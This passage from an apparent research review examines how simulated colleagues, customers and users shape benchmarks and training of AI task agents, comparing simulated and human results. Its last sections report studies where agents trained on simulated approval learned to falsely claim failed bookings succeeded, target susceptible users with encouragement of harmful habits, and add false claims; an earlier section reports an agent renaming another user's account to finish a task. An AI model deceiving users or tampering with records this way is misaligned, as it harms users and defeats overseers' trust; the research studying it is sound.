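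More recent work mostly continues in this direction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives multi-agent risks their own category, on the grounds that tests of single agents cannot predict them. The category includes collusion, errors that spread from agent to agent, harmful behaviour that nobody designed, agents working at cross-purposes, and leaks of sensitive information between settings that should stay separate. Such leaks matter for simulated people, and neither the question about action nor the one about fidelity covers them. If the shop builds its simulated customers from the records of real ones, they may repeat somebody's address or illness to the agent, and this danger grows as the simulations become more faithful.

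Other schemes sort failures by level. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, describes Bisconti and colleagues' division of collective risks into micro, meso and macro. The main lesson of this division is that agents can each follow their own rules and still collude or fail together, even if some are assigned to oversee the others. *A Survey on AgentOps* more simply separates faults inside an agent from faults between agents. Both schemes give reviewers a reason to test the whole group, which defenders of the split also accept. But they direct attention to what happens within the system. In the managers' poll, every agent and exchange could work as designed, and the fault would appear only when someone compared the answers with those of real customers.

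### Four questions on which the views part

A careful reviewer could combine these schemes, for instance by tracing where a simulation's results go and then checking fidelity wherever someone relies on them. How much the two-way split hides in practice depends on facts that no classification can supply. Its defenders and critics would expect different answers to four questions:

- Does a good score in a simulated test show that an agent is competent, or only that it can handle people who behave like the simulated ones?
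- When an agent trains on simulated people, how much of what it learns still works on real people, and how much merely exploits the habits of its training partners?
- When may a simulated group advise on or make a decision that binds real people, and is it enough that the group resembles them?
- Can agents themselves tell simulated people and services from real ones, and do they behave differently when they believe that nothing around them is real?

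## Simulated companies and customers as tests of task agents

An agent that scores well in a simulated workplace has at least shown that it can work with the simulated people there. How far this result carries over to real people depends on how many of the tasks involve a simulated person and how those simulated people differ from real ones. In TheAgentCompany, fewer than a quarter of the tasks involve a simulated colleague. In τ-bench, every task is a conversation with a simulated customer, and two research teams have repeated all or part of the benchmark with human customers.

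### Inside TheAgentCompany

In *The Agent Company*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software start-up to find out how much ordinary office work an agent can do alone. The agent gets the equivalent of a work laptop, with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can reach the firm's internal websites, which run on four open-source programs: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project planning and RocketChat for messages. The sites contain data from real software projects and material the researchers put together. Anyone can host the programs on their own machines and reset them before each run, so every agent starts from the same state.

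The benchmark has 175 tasks: 69 in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance, and 8 that fit none of these departments. One task is to fill in part of a tax form, and another is to find a time for a meeting. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks and the programs that check them.

Some tasks require information that only a coworker has. Xu and colleagues simulated these coworkers with Sotopia, a platform for role-played social encounters that Guo and colleagues list among the benchmarks for world simulation. A tool for simulating social life therefore supplies part of a test of task performance. Each coworker is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiments, whose profile gives a name, job, responsibilities and current projects. In the meeting task, Emily Zhou is free on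 Wednesday and Thursday and Liu Qiang is free only on Thursday, and the agent has to ask them both to find this out.

Each task has several checkpoints, which are intermediate goals worth a set number of points. The agent's score for a task is

*S*(partial) = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *S*(full)

where *S*(full) is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the agent has to close a "sprint", a short planning period in a software project. It moves the unfinished work to the next sprint (2 of 2 points) and notifies the people responsible (1 of 1). It downloads the project's code but fails to run a script on it (1 of 2). It never shares the report (0 of 2) or takes in the simulated manager's feedback on it (0 of 1). With 4 of 8 points, it scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0, or 25%. Seven points would have given it about 44%, and the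 eighth would have raised this to 100%.

Programs grade most of the checkpoints by inspecting files, websites or the record of what the agent did. In 51 tasks, a language model helps to judge work that is harder to check, such as a written report. That model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also played the colleagues.

Simulated colleagues take part in 41 of the 175 tasks. Even if their unrealistic behaviour reversed the result of all 41, the share of tasks completed would change by at most 23 percentage points. The other 134 tasks test whether the agent can use office software and write code, so the sim-to-real gap in those tasks has little to do with people.

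Xu et al. examined the 41 tasks and found only one run in which a simulated colleague had caused a problem, because of an ambiguous role prompt. This is evidence that the simulated colleagues follow their instructions, but nobody measured whether they behave like real ones. In the meeting example, both agree to the time the agent proposes, whereas a real colleague might not answer for days.

In the original experiments, the best agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared five ways of giving agents their tools and found that GPT-5.5 fully solved between 24% and 48% of 174 tasks, depending on the tools. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because GPT-5 now played the simulated colleagues and the researchers had first repaired faults in the published benchmark, including colleagues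 who missed messages or stopped too early. An improvement on 30.3% could therefore come from the agent, the tools or the simulated colleagues. None of the figures can be compared with human performance either, because Xu and colleagues had people confirm that the tasks were feasible but did not measure how well they did them.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 29% of the tasks involving RocketChat, about the same as its overall rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on them (29%) than overall (26%). Gemini was weaker on tasks involving ownCloud, completing only 13%. These results for the best models hardly support Xu and colleagues' conclusion, based on low RocketChat scores, that language models still lack communication skills.

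A safety reviewer can learn more from individual runs than from these percentages. In one run, a simulated colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent stopped and treated the task as finished. In another, the agent could not find the person it was supposed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that person's. An employee who did this in a real firm would be tampering with the staff directory. This second failure hardly depends on how lifelike the simulated colleagues are, because the agent renamed a user instead of talking to anyone.

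### A longer history, unassigned tasks and a lasting market

TheAgentCompany contains little beyond what its tasks need, and the agent is told what to do. Real employees usually have to find the relevant files among hundreds of others, and often have to work out for themselves what to do. Their decisions also have effects that last beyond the task. Researchers built these conditions into several simulated companies in 2026.

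In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) first reconstructed a pharmaceutical firm, PharmaCo, from the anonymised records of a real one. For each run, they fix a date and an employee's position, which together determine what the agent can see and change. Two industry experts then wrote eight tasks based on events in the firm's history. Each expert also selected the files an agent would need for each task, as benchmark developers usually do. They typically chose nine files, although employees in some positions could see 775.

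Three agents worked on the tasks, sometimes with files an expert had selected and sometimes with everything the employee could see. Over 192 runs, they met 76.7% of the marking criteria with the selected files and 68.0% with the full set. The difference came from searching, because the agents read the evidence they needed for 90.4% of the criteria with the selected files and 72.8% with the full set. Once they had found the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. The experts had therefore done part of the agents' work by selecting the files. Exchanging one expert's files for the other's also changed the result on a task by 6.6 points on average.

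The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight tasks. Hua and Lian give a 95% interval of 1.0 to 15.6 points for the 8.7-point difference, and on one task the agents did better with the full set. The three agents ranked in the same order either way, but Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full set and only 7.7 with the selected files. These results don't depend on simulated people. A test can overrate an agent by leaving out irrelevant files, just as it can by leaving out difficult customers.

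*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to find its own tasks. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, generates an organisation with six months of emails, chats, documents and business records. The agent receives a snapshot of one employee's workspace from a particular day, lists the tasks the employee still has to do, and then does those tasks. The benchmark has 120 such tasks across 44 employees.

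Programs do all the scoring. The agent gets credit for finding a task if it cites the message or record containing the request. It gets credit for an email only if it sent the right content to exactly the right people, and for a change in a business system only if it left unrelated records alone. Tasks it never found count as zero, so an agent that found 90 of the 120 tasks and averaged 0.8 on those would score 0.6 overall.

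The 17 models in the study scored between 0.234 and 0.698. The strongest models lost most of their points while carrying out tasks, usually in business systems such as those for sales and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5's main weakness was finding the tasks. It missed 60 of the 120, a problem that would not have shown up in a benchmark that assigned them.

AutoBuddy-Bench measures how often an agent identifies tasks that don't exist, but not what damage it would do by carrying them out, a gap that matters for safety. An agent may misread its workspace, for instance by treating a request that a colleague has already dealt with as still open. The benchmark records this as a mistake but only lets the agent carry out tasks that really exist.

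Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCorp*, simulate a company that persists. Agents in permanent roles run an online shop in a market that keeps changing whether or not they act. The market develops according to

*W*(*t*+1) ~ *P*( · | *W*(*t*), *D*(*t*), *Z*(*t*) )

*W*(*t*) is the state of the market in period *t*, including stock, unfinished orders and the reputation of suppliers. *D*(*t*) is the firm's decisions, and *Z*(*t*) is outside events such as a new tariff. Under the formula, the program draws the next state at random, with probabilities that depend on all three and on facts hidden from the agents, such as how much buyers care about price. The researchers can save any state and replay it with a different decision, which they cannot do with a real company's records.

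MiniCorp calculates how shoppers behave instead of role-playing them. For each of 1,000 search queries, about a third of which come from Amazon's search suggestions, the program works out which products appear and how many shoppers click and buy. Its realism therefore depends on how the market responds to a decision. The researchers check the response's direction and timing, who gains and loses, and whether one result improves at the expense of another. They report that the responses agree with patterns in studies of real markets. This is good evidence that the market is plausible, but it does not show that a strategy that is profitable in MiniCorp would be profitable for a real shop. The researchers also warn of "simulator overfitting", in which agents learn regularities that hold only in the simulator. This matters more because the researchers want to use MiniCorp to train agents as well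 as to test them.

The MiniCorp paper distinguishes its work from social simulation, where it says success means human-likeness. It judges agents by how well they run a business, so MiniCorp is a task-solving system with a simulated market attached. Its results still depend on whether the simulated shoppers' combined spending resembles that of real shoppers.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

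τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each consists of an instruction for the customer, a database, and a set of rules for the agent. Only the customer sees the instruction, so the agent has to find out through conversation what the customer wants.

In one of the shop tasks, the customer wants to change the desk lamp in an order to the cheapest one available, get the price difference on a gift card, and know how much that comes to in total. The agent has to identify the customer, look up the order, find the right lamp and make the change. A program then gives a reward of 1 if two conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

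- The database is in exactly the state that the task's authors specified. The order has to contain the cheapest lamp, and the difference has to go to a gift card.
- The agent's messages contain the information the customer asked for. The program searches them for a fixed piece of text, such as the amount of the refund.

An agent would get 0 if it exchanged the lamp correctly but never mentioned the amount, or if it chose the second-cheapest lamp.

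This makes scoring easy and consistent, but the success rate does not distinguish between types of failure. An agent that forgets to mention an amount and one that pays a refund against the rules both score 0. Finding out how often the agent does something harmful requires going back to the conversations and sorting the failures by type.

### The same tasks with human customers

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers. These people worked in three groups, and each group covered all 165 tasks, following the same instructions that the simulated customers receive. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customers.

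The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable one. One difference was that people wrote much less, with three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human customer typed only a name and a postcode, ran into an error when the agent tried to confirm their identity, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and needed three.

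To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100:

USI = [*D*1 + *D*2 + *D*3 + *D*4 + *Eval* + 100 × (1 − *ECE*)] / 6

The four *D* terms measure how similar simulated and human customers are in their style and in how they give information, deal with unclear points, and react to errors. *Eval* measures whether they rate the agent similarly. *ECE*, the expected calibration error, measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated customers is from its rate with people. The researchers group the tasks by difficulty, take the size of the difference at each level, and average these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. An *ECE* of 0.1 means the two rates differ by 10 percentage points on average.

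DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with an index of 76.0, calculated from its four *D* scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6), an *Eval* of 74.3 and an *ECE* of 0.119. The researchers got 92.7 when they compared the groups of people with one another.

The separate measures are more informative than the index. The simulators differ most from people in style, but their effect on the agent's success rate can be much closer to the human one. GPT-4o's style score was only 31.5, but its *ECE* was 0.096, nearly as good as the 0.081 for two groups of people. The most obvious differences may matter least, so a reviewer can't judge a simulator by reading a few of its conversations.

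Better simulators are hard to make. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike, except within the GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or write like people also did poorly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to trouble following complicated role-play instructions. In a small experiment, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

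Zhou and colleagues also asked the human customers whether the agent had completed the task. The customers judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations to which τ-bench gave a reward of 0, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those with a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic score, and later audits did find errors in some of τ-bench's tasks. But a customer who gets a refund against the shop's rules may well call the conversation a success. The database check is a better guide than customers' answers to whether the agent followed the rules, though not to whether customers felt helped.

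The human customers were also playing a role. They had not bought an air purifier and could not lose any money. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this. Their experiment therefore measures how much simulated customers differ from people acting as customers. Someone with their own money at stake might argue for longer than either.

### Which customers the simulation resembles

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others, using τ-bench's shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Their first experiment had no human customers and varied only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points without changing the agent.

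For the comparison with people, they sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, from never to every time. They chose three tasks from each of the six levels, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The differences at individual levels were larger, averaging 15.1 points. With these participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and in only 39.0% on the tasks it had solved three times out of five.

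Part of this pattern would probably appear even with perfect simulated customers. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has about a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Seshadri and colleagues would then have put the task in the hardest group by bad luck, and it would have looked easier when people tried it. This possibility makes the errors at each level less certain, but it does not explain the differences between groups of people, because the tasks were sorted the same way for all of them.

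The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the United States, the researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group they recruited in every country.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Average difference from simulated customers |
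|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated customers matched speakers of Standard American English best, and speakers of AAVE and Indian participants worst. The differences in success rate between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American groups is better supported, and it remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of those with AAVE speakers. For people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were that age. Since the groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show that the wording of the messages caused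 the difference.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They judged the agent alone to be at fault in 49% of those with simulated customers and 24% of those with people, and the customer alone to be at fault in 40% and 62%, respectively. People misunderstood things or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might never notice that it doesn't help confused customers.

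Changing the prompts made the simulated customers match some groups better and others worse. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to be less polite, the average difference shrank by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulated customers a typical name and a city from each country, the match improved by 7.9 points for India and got worse by 8.6 for Kenya. A shop would have to check each change against the people it serves.

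### From a test score to a safety claim

A safety claim is usually a claim that an agent is good enough for some use. Suppose the refund shop will let its agent work unsupervised if it handles at least 70% of conversations correctly. An agent like the one Zhou and colleagues tested would pass with the most favourable simulated customers (77.8%) but fail with people (63.6%). The shop would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations and get about 36. If it had hired only enough staff to correct the failures it expected, more than a third of the actual failures would go uncorrected.

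An average success rate can also be right for the shop as a whole but wrong for many of its customers. Seshadri and colleagues got a 50% success rate with simulated customers, which is almost exactly the agent's rate with speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points higher than its rate with speakers of AAVE. A test with one kind of simulated customer could not support a promise by the shop that its agent would serve all customers equally well.

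Claims about rare harms are the hardest to support. If an agent made an unauthorised payment in 1% of conversations, it would complete 300 conversations without making one only about 5% of the time. A developer who sees 300 clean conversations might therefore conclude that the true rate is below 1%. That conclusion is sound only if the simulated customers include the kinds of people who provoke such payments, in realistic proportions. If the agent pays only when somebody threatens to sue, and no simulated customer ever does, 30,000 clean conversations would be no better evidence about the danger than 300.

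A harmful act in simulation is stronger evidence about an agent than the absence of one. An agent that breaks the rules by paying out money to a polite simulated customer has shown that it can do so, even if the customer is unrealistic. The agent that renamed a user in TheAgentCompany is an example. Researchers who build simulated companies to look for misconduct rely on the same reasoning. But an ordinary failure to complete a task in simulation does not show that the agent can't complete it. The agent in the study by Seshadri and colleagues sometimes succeeded with people on tasks it had never completed in simulation.

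Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers remain valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and for comparing many agents. Developers could test widely with simulated customers, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Any claim about real users would need the tests with people.

This is reasonable advice, but the usefulness of the comparisons is still partly an assumption. Each study tested only one agent with human customers, GPT-5.2 in one and GPT-4o in the other, so neither could show whether the agent that does better in simulation also does better with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulated part with a second agent and found that the ranking of the simulators largely held, but this does not show whether a ranking of agents would hold with people.

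Repeatability is also limited, because the same simulated customers must remain available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ran the simulated colleagues in the original version of TheAgentCompany, was retired in October 2025, and Seshadri and colleagues decided against using it for that reason. A shop that wants to compare this year's agent with last year's should therefore run both with the same simulated customers. If the old customers are no longer available, it has to retest the old agent with the new ones.

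## Simulated users as trainers of task agents

The faults of simulated users can affect how an agent trained on them performs with real people. In one fairly direct test, researchers trained several copies of an assistant, varying only the simulated user, and then had 283 people try some of the copies. People liked the copy trained with the most common kind of simulated user no better than the untrained assistant, although its scores in simulation had risen a lot. A simulated user built from real conversations produced a better assistant. In other experiments, agents learned to flatter or deceive because simulated people rewarded it.

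### The training loop

Training starts by giving the simulated user a goal, such as getting a refund for a broken kettle. The agent can't see this goal. The simulated user writes the first message, and the agent reads the conversation so far and replies, perhaps after looking up an order. The two take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation or the conversation reaches a set length. The agent then gets a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers inside the language model that determine what it writes. The simulated user's parameters stay the same.

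Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, took their simulated users' goals from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model summarised what each person wanted. The simulated user then pursued that goal for up to five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.

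The reward can come from a program that checks the result (as in τ-bench), another language model acting as a judge, or the simulated user's own rating. Suh and colleagues used two judges that could read the user's hidden goal, so they could assess whether the assistant had addressed it.

Even when the simulated user has no part in the reward, its replies determine which situations the agent practises. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups simulated users with simulated websites and command lines as "text world models", because each predicts in words what will follow an action. This is another reason why the two survey categories are hard to apply to training, where the algorithm treats a customer built to simulate a person as part of the agent's surroundings.

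### How GRPO assigns credit

Recent experiments mostly use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the results. Each conversation gets an advantage, which says how much better or worse it went than the others in its group:

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

*Rᵢ* is the reward for conversation *i*, *μ* is the group's average reward, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero.

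Suppose the refund shop's agent has four conversations with a simulated customer who insists on cash. It keeps to the rules in one and pays out in three, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful conversation gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. The algorithm makes the agent's words in the successful conversation more likely and those in the other three less likely. It also limits the size of each step. With a limit of 20%, for example, the training objective stops increasing once a word in the successful conversation has become 20% more likely.

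If the simulated customer instead always accepts the first refusal, the agent passes all four times. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from these conversations.

When the reward is a rating, simulated customers distort training if their generosity depends on what the agent does. Equal generosity is harmless, because adding a point to every rating also adds a point to the average and leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose two of four replies explain that the rules entitle the customer to store credit, and the other two present the credit as a special favour. Real customers would rate the explanations 7 out of 10 and the favours 5, giving advantages of +1 and −1. If simulated customers rate the explanations 7 and the favours 9, the advantages become −1 and +1, so the agent learns to present the credit as a favour instead of explaining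 the rules.

GRPO also gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. If the agent sensibly asks for a missing order number and later breaks the rules by paying cash, training discourages the question as much as the payment.

### Changing only the simulated user

The current line of work took shape in 2025. CollabLLM trained assistants to collaborate with a user over several turns. SWEET-RL tried to identify which turns contributed to success, using a second model that had information the agent lacked. UserRL (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offered eight training environments with a common interface. It found that agents needed to imitate some examples before they could learn much from trial and error, and that scoring whole conversations worked better than scoring turns separately. It also reports that the trained models did well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations,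 with real ones.

To isolate the effect of the simulated user, Suh and colleagues then trained copies of one small assistant with the same algorithm and judges, and built all the simulated users from a single larger model. The simplest was only told to play a person with a certain goal. The second began with a message from a real person, and the third received a random personality, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, they trained the larger model further on people's messages in WildChat. This "learned" user tends to withhold information and be ambiguous, as people often do.

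In the test with people, each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the learned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. Participants often found the assistant trained with the role-player thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

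In simulation, the assistant trained with the role-player had looked very successful. When it talked to the role-player, its score from the judges, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 68.5 before training to 88.5 after. With the learned user, which it had not trained with, it scored 72.9, compared with 60.9 for the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the learned user scored 82.5 with that user and 88.7 with the role-player, slightly above the 88.5 of the assistant trained with the role-player.

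Testing with a second simulated user therefore ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but it suggested a 12-point improvement where people noticed none. Part of that improvement may reflect the judges' preferences, which the assistants were trained to satisfy. The simulated conversations also covered many subjects, while people tried only writing tasks. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any trained agent that has interacted only with simulated users.

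Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests with a checklist for each answer. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the three role-players raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and training with the learned user raised it to 61.5%. Making the role-player more realistic helped, but not as much as using the learned user. Running the role-player on a more capable model brought no clear gain, whereas a larger learned user raised the result to 64.8%.

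The learned user's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming. This fits the idea that a simulator's faults matter most where the user's reactions shape the result. A refund agent does both kinds of work, since looking up a rule has a correct answer, but explaining a refusal to an angry customer depends on what the customer says next.

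### More lifelike and more difficult users

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated user, also called MIMESIS, intended as a better training partner for task agents. The simulator first learned to continue real conversations from the user's side. It then learned from a dataset in which people explained why they had sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. Finally, the researchers rewarded it for reproducing 13 kinds of behaviour they had found in that dataset, such as judging an answer by unstated standards, repeatedly adding demands, or refusing to clarify a request.

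The researchers used GRPO to train two agents, one with MIMESIS playing the user and the other with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, scoring 29.54 on average compared with 26.10. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

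Such a consistent lead makes it unlikely that the agent had merely learned the quirks of one partner. But all nine test users were language models, which may share faults, such as being too cooperative. The comparison also includes no untrained agent, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. The researchers make comparisons with real people only when assessing the simulator itself. They report that an agent's success rate on τ-bench with the purpose-built simulators came within 10.3 points of its rate with people. However, the success rate with people that they give for GPT-5.5 is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, so the comparison may mix two agents.

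Phan and colleagues also found a way to train the agent on what the simulated user "thinks". After each reply from the agent, MIMESIS writes a private thought and then its next message. Another model turns these into a short coaching note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent reads the note and recalculates how likely it would be to write each word of the original reply. The word then gets the weight

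*g* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*Δ))

where Δ is the logarithm of the word's probability with the note minus the logarithm without it, and *β* sets how strongly the weight responds. If *β* is 1, a word that becomes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.67, and one that becomes half as likely gets 0.33. Training reinforces the words according to these weights, in addition to using the ordinary reward.

The coaching raised the average from 29.54 to 31.09. It also makes the agent more dependent on the simulation, because the agent now learns from an invented opinion as well as from the outcome. Phan and colleagues point out that a model generates the thoughts and that they are not observations of anyone's mind.

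*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training with difficult simulated users is enough to make an agent robust. A cooperative simulated user wrote its replies as usual, and a program then replaced each sentence with the word "inaudible" at a probability of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The simulated user had no information about what the agent had missed. The task and the information available to the user stayed the same, so the researchers could measure the effect of the missing sentences alone.

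On the shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, an agent trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time when it received complete replies and 41.2% of the time at the highest rate of deletion. An agent trained at that rate succeeded 47.1% and 39.2% of the time, so it was no better even under the conditions it had trained in. On the ToolWOZ booking tasks, the two agents did about equally well with missing sentences, at 74.6% and 74.8%. Mixing easy and difficult users, or gradually increasing the difficulty, brought no improvement distinguishable from chance. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask for missing information five times as often, but it hardly succeeded more often.

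Bao and colleagues think part of the problem is that GRPO gives every turn the same credit. In their alternative, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. The algorithm can then compare turns from different conversations that reached the same situation. On the booking tasks with the worst deletions, a smaller agent trained this way succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. Three runs of one setup differed by as much as 6.1 points, so this 4.8-point gain needs to be replicated.

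These experiments didn't include real people either, and deleting sentences imitates only users who leave out information. A customer who argues gives the agent something to respond to, so the shop might still benefit from adding insistent customers to its training. It would have to measure the benefit, since agents don't necessarily learn to handle a difficulty by encountering it.

### When the simulated user gives the reward

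A language-model judge adds a lot of computation to training because it has to read every conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) has the simulated user rate the assistant instead. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a hidden evaluation that includes a thought about the assistant's last reply and a rating from 1 to 5. The assistant trains to raise its average rating.

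This cut the computation by more than half without making the assistant worse. On WildBench, the assistant met 41.4% of the requirements after training on the simulator's ratings and 41.1% after training with a separate judge, up from 28.8% before training. An assistant trained with an ordinary role-player and a judge reached 39.8%, so the choice of simulated user made much less difference than the training itself.

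The simulator learned from ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated by inferring what users in WildChat conversations had thought of each reply. Naous and colleagues tested the simulator on 909 other conversations that people had rated. The correlation between the simulated and human ratings was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For models that had only been instructed to act as users, it was 0.24 to 0.34.

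The trained simulators are an improvement, but a correlation of 0.4 is low enough that an assistant could earn higher ratings in ways that people wouldn't reward. The WildBench test might not reveal this, because people wrote the requests but didn't talk to the trained assistants, and the judge was again Gemini 3.1 Pro. An assistant that had learned what Gemini rates highly would score well both times.

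### What agents learned that nobody wanted

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown that training on users' approval can go badly. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used an older algorithm that learns from individual good and bad examples rather than by comparing groups of them.

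In one setting, users asked for a flight or another booking, and the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor feedback when the agent admitted it, so the agent learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the agent stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter often missed.

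In another setting, simulated users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, to an agent acting as a therapist. The researchers made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement. The agent learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habit, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this agent and the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples during training improved the agent's scores on such tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

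Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their settings unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show how training on such feedback affects a model, but not how often real people give it. They argue that a very small minority of such users is enough to produce the bad behaviour. They ran no tests with real users, partly for ethical reasons, but cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period in which models trained on feedback learned to mislead human evaluators.

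More lifelike simulated users would not have prevented this, because some people do respond well to flattery, and an agent trained on a simulation that includes them can learn to exploit them. The mistake is treating approval as proof that the agent has helped.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied agents that compete for an audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of every item. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose one. Training made the model more likely to write like the version most of them chose. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the comments.

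The gain in sales carried over to people. Simulated customers preferred the pitches from a Llama model trained by the second method to those from the untrained model 55.9% of the time, and people preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Suh and colleagues got a much worse result with a role-played user. One likely reason for the difference is that choosing between two product descriptions takes a single step. In a conversation, an unrealistic reply from the simulated user also changes what the agent does next, so errors can build up.

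Some of the trained models also became less honest, despite instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail not in the product information. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. GPT-4o checked all the texts for such problems. The table shows how many it flagged before and after training by the second method.

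| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

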